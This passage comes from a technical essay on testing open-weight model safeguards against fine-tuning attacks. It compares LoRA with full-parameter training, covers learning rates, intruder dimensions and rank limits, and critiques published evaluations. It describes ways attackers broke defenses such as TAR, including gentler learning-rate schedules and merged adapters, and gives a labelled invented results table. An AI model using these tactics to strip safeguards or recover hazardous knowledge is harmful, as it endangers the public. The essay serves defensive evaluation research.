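The factor of 10 has no settled explanation. Schulman and colleagues tried to derive it and got a ratio equal to the model's width divided by 2α, which would be 64 for a width of 4,096 and an α of 32. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) proposes that the best learning rate depends on which of LoRA's two matrices starts at zero. If A starts at zero and B is random, the first change in W becomes −ηs²BBᵀG, which restricts the outputs instead of the inputs. The theory predicts that, with a suitable scale, the best rate for this version follows the same rule as for full-parameter training. *Precision-Aware Learning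 Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that the two rates matched when only the last block of layers in a small model was trained.

A poorly chosen learning rate can greatly reduce LoRA's accuracy. In *One Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), Llama 2 7B reached an average accuracy of 77.6% at LoRA's best rate, but only 66.2% at a quarter of that rate and 61.1% at 2.5 times that rate. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) held PiSSA, a LoRA variant, at the lower of TAR's two rates and varied only the batch size. Accuracy peaked at 16.1%, compared with about 20.6% when the rate could vary.

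The choice of learning rate can even change which method looks better. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared the two methods at classifying prompts as safe or unsafe. At the rates chosen in advance, full-parameter training led by 2.06 percentage points. Both methods did best at a quarter of those rates, where LoRA gained 3.4 points and full-parameter training gained only 0.2, which was enough to close the gap. LoRA's original rate was too high in this case, so raising the rate is not always the right correction. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *lora primer*, people often keep their full-parameter rate by mistake when they switch to LoRA.

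A learning rate that was too low may explain why LoRA was only partly successful against TAR in chemistry and cybersecurity. In biology, though, the low rate may have helped the attacker. By the factor-of-10 rule, LoRA at TAR's rates is about as gentle as full-parameter training at a tenth of those rates, and full-parameter attacks also beat TAR when they used a lower rate or raised it more gradually.

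TAR's weakness to LoRA in biology could thus be partly a weakness to any fine-tuning at a low learning rate. The published attacks can't show whether it is, because none ran LoRA at ten times the usual rate. If such a run failed where the slower ones succeeded, the learning rate would be the better explanation. If it also succeeded, low rank would become a more plausible cause.

### Intruder dimensions

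Shuttleworth and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the two methods reach different weights. They compared the strongest directions in each weight matrix before and after fine-tuning. To find these directions, they used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces, each with an input direction and an output direction (its singular vectors) and a strength (its singular value).

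After full-parameter training, the strongest directions in the weight matrix were nearly the same as before. After LoRA, some of the strongest directions had little similarity to any direction in the original matrix, and Shuttleworth and colleagues call these intruder dimensions. In Llama 2 7B, LoRA produced them at ranks up to at least 256. At rank 2,048, a model trained on mathematics had none and closely resembled one trained with full-parameter updates.

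The weights differed even when the two methods performed about equally well. RoBERTa, a small model that classifies text, scored 87.5% on one task with full-parameter training and 87.0% with rank-8 LoRA, yet only the LoRA version had many intruder dimensions.

Intruder dimensions also caused some of the damage to other abilities. In a rank-256 model trained on mathematics, Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength. This undid a third of the loss on the kind of text used in pretraining and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. LoRA usually did less damage than full-parameter training, but at high learning rates it produced more intruders and did more damage. This may help explain why studies disagree about which method does less damage.

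Later work supports the basic finding that intruder dimensions are common in LoRA models, but shows that low rank does not always produce them. *VeFA* (2025) found them in a larger version of RoBERTa. *The Intruder Threshold* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), a preprint, found them in 91% of Mistral 7B's adapted matrices after rank-256 training, in 8% to 17% of those in Llama and Qwen models, and in none of those in OLMo 2. Halving the learning rate cut Mistral's share to 27%.

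Xie and Alanwar explain the contrast by how concentrated each update is. A new direction becomes prominent only if its strength passes a threshold set by the original matrix. An update spread evenly over 16 directions gives each one a quarter of its total size (√(1/16)), while an update of the same total size spread evenly over 400 gives each one a twentieth (√(1/400)). In their experiments, full-parameter updates spread over roughly 345 directions in Llama 3.1 8B and 385 in Qwen2.5 7B, and the threshold was typically 100 to 200 times the strength of the strongest new direction.

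This suggests why resistance to one kind of update might not carry over to the other. A defense trained against full-parameter attacks is exposed to many small changes spread over hundreds of directions, but may never be exposed to a few strong ones. With LoRA, the defense may miss the small, widely spread changes instead. Neither study tested a defended model or measured refusals, so this explanation is a hypothesis even if the measurements hold for ordinary training.

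### What a fixed rank cannot reach

A defense that passes only LoRA tests has another weakness, because full-parameter training can make changes that LoRA cannot. Suppose that restoring a harmful ability required changing a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix equally strongly in all 4,096 directions. A rank-16 update could make at most 16/4,096 of that change, or 0.4%, measured by squared size, regardless of the learning rate or number of steps. Full-parameter training could make the whole change if the optimizer found it.

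The limit applies to one particular change in one matrix, so LoRA might still restore the ability through a different change, since many different weights can produce similar answers. The limit proves that the two update classes differ, but not that any real defense depends on the difference.

Full-parameter training also changes parts of the model that LoRA usually doesn't. In the reinforcement learning runs in *What Broke & Why* (2026), LoRA did not change the table that converts tokens into numbers, the output layer, or the small normalization layers that rescale activations. Full-parameter training changed all three, and its total change to the weights was about seven times larger. A defense could pass every ordinary LoRA test and still fail because of a change to one of these parts.

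A LoRA attacker can get around the rank limit by merging a trained adapter into the weights and then training another. Two rank-16 updates can add up to a rank-32 change, and 256 such updates could in principle produce any change to a matrix 4,096 wide. Shuttleworth and colleagues used this procedure to train RoBERTa on six tasks in turn. It worked, but each task added new intruder dimensions, and the LoRA models lost earlier skills faster than the fully fine-tuned model. Repeating the procedure many times to gain rank might reduce the model's general ability.

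Theory about LoRA training doesn't close the gap either. *On the Convergence Rate of LoRA Gradient Descent* proves that the smallest gradient reached in T steps shrinks at least as fast as 1/log T. This bound falls slowly, since going from 100 steps to 10,000 only halves it. A small gradient also means only that the loss is nearly flat, which is true both at a harmful solution and in the region where the full-parameter attack stalled in the two-by-two example.

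## How should a safeguard be tested against both?

A developer who claims that a safeguard resists fine-tuning should have attacked it with both full-parameter updates and LoRA, and searched for the best settings for each. Because an attacker can pick whichever method works, the developer should also have published the strongest attack from each search rather than only an average over all the attacks. Few published tests meet this standard. *TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) compared defenses using only full-parameter attacks, and in OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues don't say whether they updated all the parameters or used a parameter-efficient method.

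### What a claim should include

The TL-15 rating for safes, which Qi and colleagues cite as an example, specifies which tools a safe withstands and for how long. A similar claim about LoRA should specify the range of ranks, which matrices had adapters, and a limit on steps, computation or money. Qi and colleagues add that whoever makes the claim should search extensively through all the tools it covers. By that standard, two LoRA runs at a single rank aren't enough to claim that a safeguard resists LoRA.

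Unlike a burglar, who has to open each safe separately, one person who removes a model's safeguard can share the result with everyone. The limit in a claim should therefore reflect the most capable attacker the developer is worried about, even if such attackers are rare.

A claim also needs a failure threshold and a minimum utility for the attacked model. A developer might promise, for example, that WMDP biology accuracy will stay below 40% in any attacked model that keeps at least 90% of its original MMLU-Pro score. Setting both numbers before the attacks begin prevents the developer from choosing them to suit the results.

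A model that passes tests with both full-parameter and parameter-efficient fine-tuning may still be vulnerable to other kinds of tampering. Two 2026 studies, one by Kuo and colleagues and the other titled *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, found that defended models also fail against tampering that needs no training.

### Running the test

A test that supports such a claim could go as follows:

1. Attack the same model without the defense, using each update class. If LoRA fails here too, its failure against the defended model means nothing.
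2. Run a separate sweep for each class against the defended model, with the same number of trials.
3. Study the failed runs for signs of how the defense works, and design new attacks around it.
4. Repeat the strongest few attacks from each class with new random seeds, and score them on questions that played no part in choosing them.
5. For each class, report the highest score, the share of repeated runs that succeeded, and the mean.

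Running more seeds can't replace separate learning-rate sweeps for each method. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* used 15 seeds per method. At the learning rates chosen in advance, full-parameter training led LoRA by 1.17 to 2.95 percentage points (90% confidence interval), and ten of the 15 LoRA runs scored below the worst full-parameter run. Better learning rates closed the gap. *Learning Rate Matters* re-tested ten LoRA methods and similarly found that poor tuning had made some of them look like advances over ordinary LoRA.

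The learning-rate sweeps also have to cover a wide range. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, the best rates among those tried for LoRA and full-parameter training differed by a median factor of about 33. The loss changed little near the best rate, so missing it slightly would do no harm. But a tester who followed the usual rule, which sets LoRA's rate at about ten times the full-parameter rate, might run a weaker LoRA attack than a real attacker would.

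Step 3 matters because no fixed list of attacks is complete. Qi and colleagues found the gentler schedule that broke TAR by plotting the gradients from attacks that had failed against it. Casper and colleagues note that nobody yet knows which attack settings a test must include and which are redundant.

The new questions in step 4 correct for luck. If 40 attacked models all had a true accuracy of 30%, and their errors were independent, the best of them would typically score about 33% on a test of 868 questions and about 40% on a test of 100. A developer who reported the best score would overstate the attack's effect.

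This testing is inexpensive for a small model. Running 500 steps on an 8-billion-weight model takes about 50 GPU-minutes with full-parameter training and 40 with LoRA, based on Qi and colleagues' estimates of computation and the GPU speed assumed earlier. Forty trials of each method, plus five repeats of each method's three best settings, take about 82 GPU-hours, or $245 at $3 an hour. The same test would cost a little over $2,000 for a 70-billion-weight model. Evaluation and staff time would add to both figures.

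### Equal steps or equal money?

A tester who wants to compare the two classes, or set one limit for both, has to decide what counts as equal effort. Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, computation and effort among the measures in use, and the field has not settled on one. The choice matters because LoRA needs much less memory than full-parameter training and about 4 operations per weight per token instead of about 6.

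| What the tester holds equal | What follows |
|---|---|
| Steps, with equal batches | LoRA uses about a third less computation |
| Tokens | whichever attack has the smaller batches gets more steps |
| Computation | LoRA gets about 1.5 times as many steps |
| Memory | on one 80 GB GPU, LoRA can train an 8-billion-weight model, but standard full-parameter training can't |
| Money | similar to equal computation for someone who rents several GPUs, and to equal memory for someone who owns one |

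Limiting computation instead of training steps can change which attack looks stronger, even when the model and the attacks stay the same. Suppose that full-parameter training breaks a defense after 480 steps and LoRA after 600. If the limit is 500 steps, only the full-parameter attack succeeds. Now suppose the limit is 2,500 operations per weight for each token in a batch. Full-parameter training uses 6 of these operations per step, so it has to stop after 416 steps and fails. LoRA uses 4, so it can run for 625 steps and succeeds.

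LoRA's saving per step doesn't guarantee that the whole run will take fewer GPU-hours. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) chose the best schedule for each method in three model families. LoRA took fewer GPU-hours in two of them but more in the third, where its best schedule was longer.

To compare the two attacks fairly on equal numbers of training tokens, a tester also has to search over batch sizes for each. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* found that, with one pass through the same data, smaller batches gave more steps and a lower loss.

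For a claim about attackers, money is probably the best limit, because it is what an attacker runs out of. The budget should cover the whole search, including failed runs. GPU prices change, so testers should also record the steps, tokens, GPU-hours and peak memory of every run. Readers could then work out what a hobbyist with one graphics card could do, which a dollar limit alone would not show.

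### An invented example

Imagine that a developer has suppressed biology knowledge in an 8-billion-weight model. WMDP biology accuracy is 70% without the defense and 27% with it. Before testing, the developer set a pass mark of 40%, a limit of 500 steps and a 10% utility constraint. All of the runs below stayed within the constraint. **These results are invented.**

| Attack | Runs | Mean accuracy | Highest accuracy | Runs above 40% |
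|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-parameter, biology papers | 20 | 29% | 36% | 0 |
| Full-parameter, biology textbooks | 20 | 31% | 38% | 0 |
| LoRA, biology papers | 5 | 52% | 64% | 4 |
| LoRA, biology textbooks | 5 | 44% | 61% | 3 |
| All attacks | 50 | 33.6% | 64% | 7 |

The overall mean of 33.6% passes easily, even though 7 of the 10 LoRA runs broke the defense and the best of them recovered 37 of the 43 points that the defense had removed. Giving the two classes equal weight corrects for the small number of LoRA runs but doesn't solve the problem. The full-parameter runs average 30% and the LoRA runs 48%, so the mean of the two is 39%, which still passes.

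The narrowest claim these results support is roughly this: "In 40 full-parameter runs of up to 500 steps, on two biology datasets and within the listed settings, the model never exceeded 38% on WMDP biology. Under the same limits, LoRA exceeded the 40% pass mark in 7 of 10 runs and reached 64%." The second sentence is essential because a reader who saw only the first might reasonably assume that a model that withstands full-parameter training also withstands LoRA.

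Even the full-parameter result, zero successes in 40 runs, is weaker than it looks. If the runs were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who tried ten times would have roughly an even chance of succeeding at least once. Ten LoRA runs are too few to estimate LoRA's success rate precisely, but they are enough to show that the defense fails.

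The developer could still use this result to decide which attacks to add to the defense's training. But it does not justify releasing the weights on the assumption that attackers can't recover the knowledge.

### What testers do now

Dahlgren and Muhamed built TamperTest to make defenses easier to compare. They assume an attacker who uses full-parameter fine-tuning to recover hazardous knowledge, and they ran four such attacks on 11 models. Each attack lasted 500 steps, with a check every 100 steps. At each check, they calculate

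score = (1 − WMDP biology accuracy) × general ability

where general ability is the mean accuracy on three other tests. The final result is the area under this score over the whole attack, scaled so that it works as an average.

The regular checks improve on testing only before and after an attack because they show roughly when a defense fails. Publishing the first check at which each update class succeeded would give the closest equivalent to a safe's fifteen minutes. The single final number is less useful because it can be high even when the attacker ends up with the knowledge. Suppose that WMDP accuracy stays at 25% for 400 steps and then jumps to 70%, while general ability stays at 60%. The score is 0.45 for four fifths of the attack and 0.18 for the rest, so the average is about 0.40, which is higher than that of any of the 11 models in the study.

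The published ranking has other problems. A Llama 3 model with latent adversarial training, a defense that disturbs a model's activations during training, scored 0.321, and an undefended Llama 3.1 model scored 0.316. Halving the batch size changed the undefended model's result by 0.022, more than four times the gap between the two models. The TAR model came last, at 0.145, because its general ability averaged only 0.144. Its safety score averaged 0.917, which implies a WMDP accuracy of about 8%. The model had probably stopped giving valid answers, since guessing would give 25%.

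Dahlgren and Muhamed report that the rankings were stable across the four attacks, which used different training data. However, all four used the same learning rate and update class. The rankings might change with LoRA, particularly for TAR, which LoRA has already broken in other tests.

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is harder to classify. In the August 2025 version, Wallace and colleagues describe further reinforcement learning with the training system OpenAI uses for its reasoning models, but they don't say whether they trained every weight or only adapters. With that system and a budget of perhaps seven figures, OpenAI could easily have used full-parameter training, and it may well have done so, but this is a guess.

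The choice between LoRA and full-parameter training probably matters little for removing refusals, since LoRA has matched full-parameter training in other reinforcement learning experiments. It could matter more for adding knowledge. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material from the model's pretraining data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that further pretraining, for example on the filtered documents, might add more capability than reinforcement learning did. Full-parameter training should have its clearest advantage in absorbing a large body of new text, which they did not test.

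METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the study's methods before the release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI says it adopted nine. OpenAI had asked for suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days. The six most urgent included describing the attacker's computing power, expertise and data, but none of the six concerned the class of update. METR also asked for clear criteria for deciding that a model had reached the "High" risk level. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them, so outsiders can't check the model's results against them.

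Most developers have reported even less. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten of the most downloaded language-model families released in 2025, each from a different organization. Only OpenAI reported any tests of tampering, and none of the ten developers mentioned training a model to resist it. The other nine reported no results for either kind of fine-tuning, although some may have run tests without publishing them. The survey ends in October 2025, so it doesn't cover models released in 2026.

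Casper and colleagues also compare the claims in defense papers with other researchers' findings. The papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, whereas in independent attacks the best defenses last only several hundred steps. Some of this gap may come from the different units, since 10,000 examples make just 313 steps at 32 examples per batch. But some of it is real. TAR's creators, for example, first claimed resistance for 5,000 steps and later limited the claim to 500. Casper and colleagues point out that even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost only tens of dollars.

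### When a LoRA test is enough

One successful LoRA attack is enough to refute a developer's claim that a safeguard resists fine-tuning in general. LoRA is therefore a good first test, especially for large models, where full-parameter training needs several machines. A team still developing a defense can use it to discard weak versions without much compute.

LoRA is also a reasonable guide to how easily an attacker can remove ordinary refusal training, since tuned attacks of both classes do so about equally well. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, full-parameter training reached an equal or lower loss than LoRA in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of the full-parameter improvement. This gives an idea of how much a LoRA test might miss on ordinary tasks. A model that only just passes a LoRA test is more likely to fail a full-parameter one than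 a model that passes by a wide margin.

LoRA is not a reliable substitute for full-parameter training on every model. In one of the three model families in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, LoRA reached only about half the accuracy of full-parameter training. Testing such a model with LoRA alone could lead testers to seriously underestimate an attacker. Running both methods once on the undefended model, as in step 1, would reveal this gap before anyone relied on the LoRA test.

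A safeguard needs full-parameter tests if it was trained to resist LoRA attacks, as AntiDote was, because passing more LoRA tests may only show that the training worked as intended. It also needs them if it depends on the model lacking certain knowledge and the attacker has a large amount of text to teach the model, or if it depends on parts of the model that LoRA usually doesn't change, such as the table that converts tokens into numbers. A defense trained only against full-parameter attacks, such as TAR, needs LoRA tests most.
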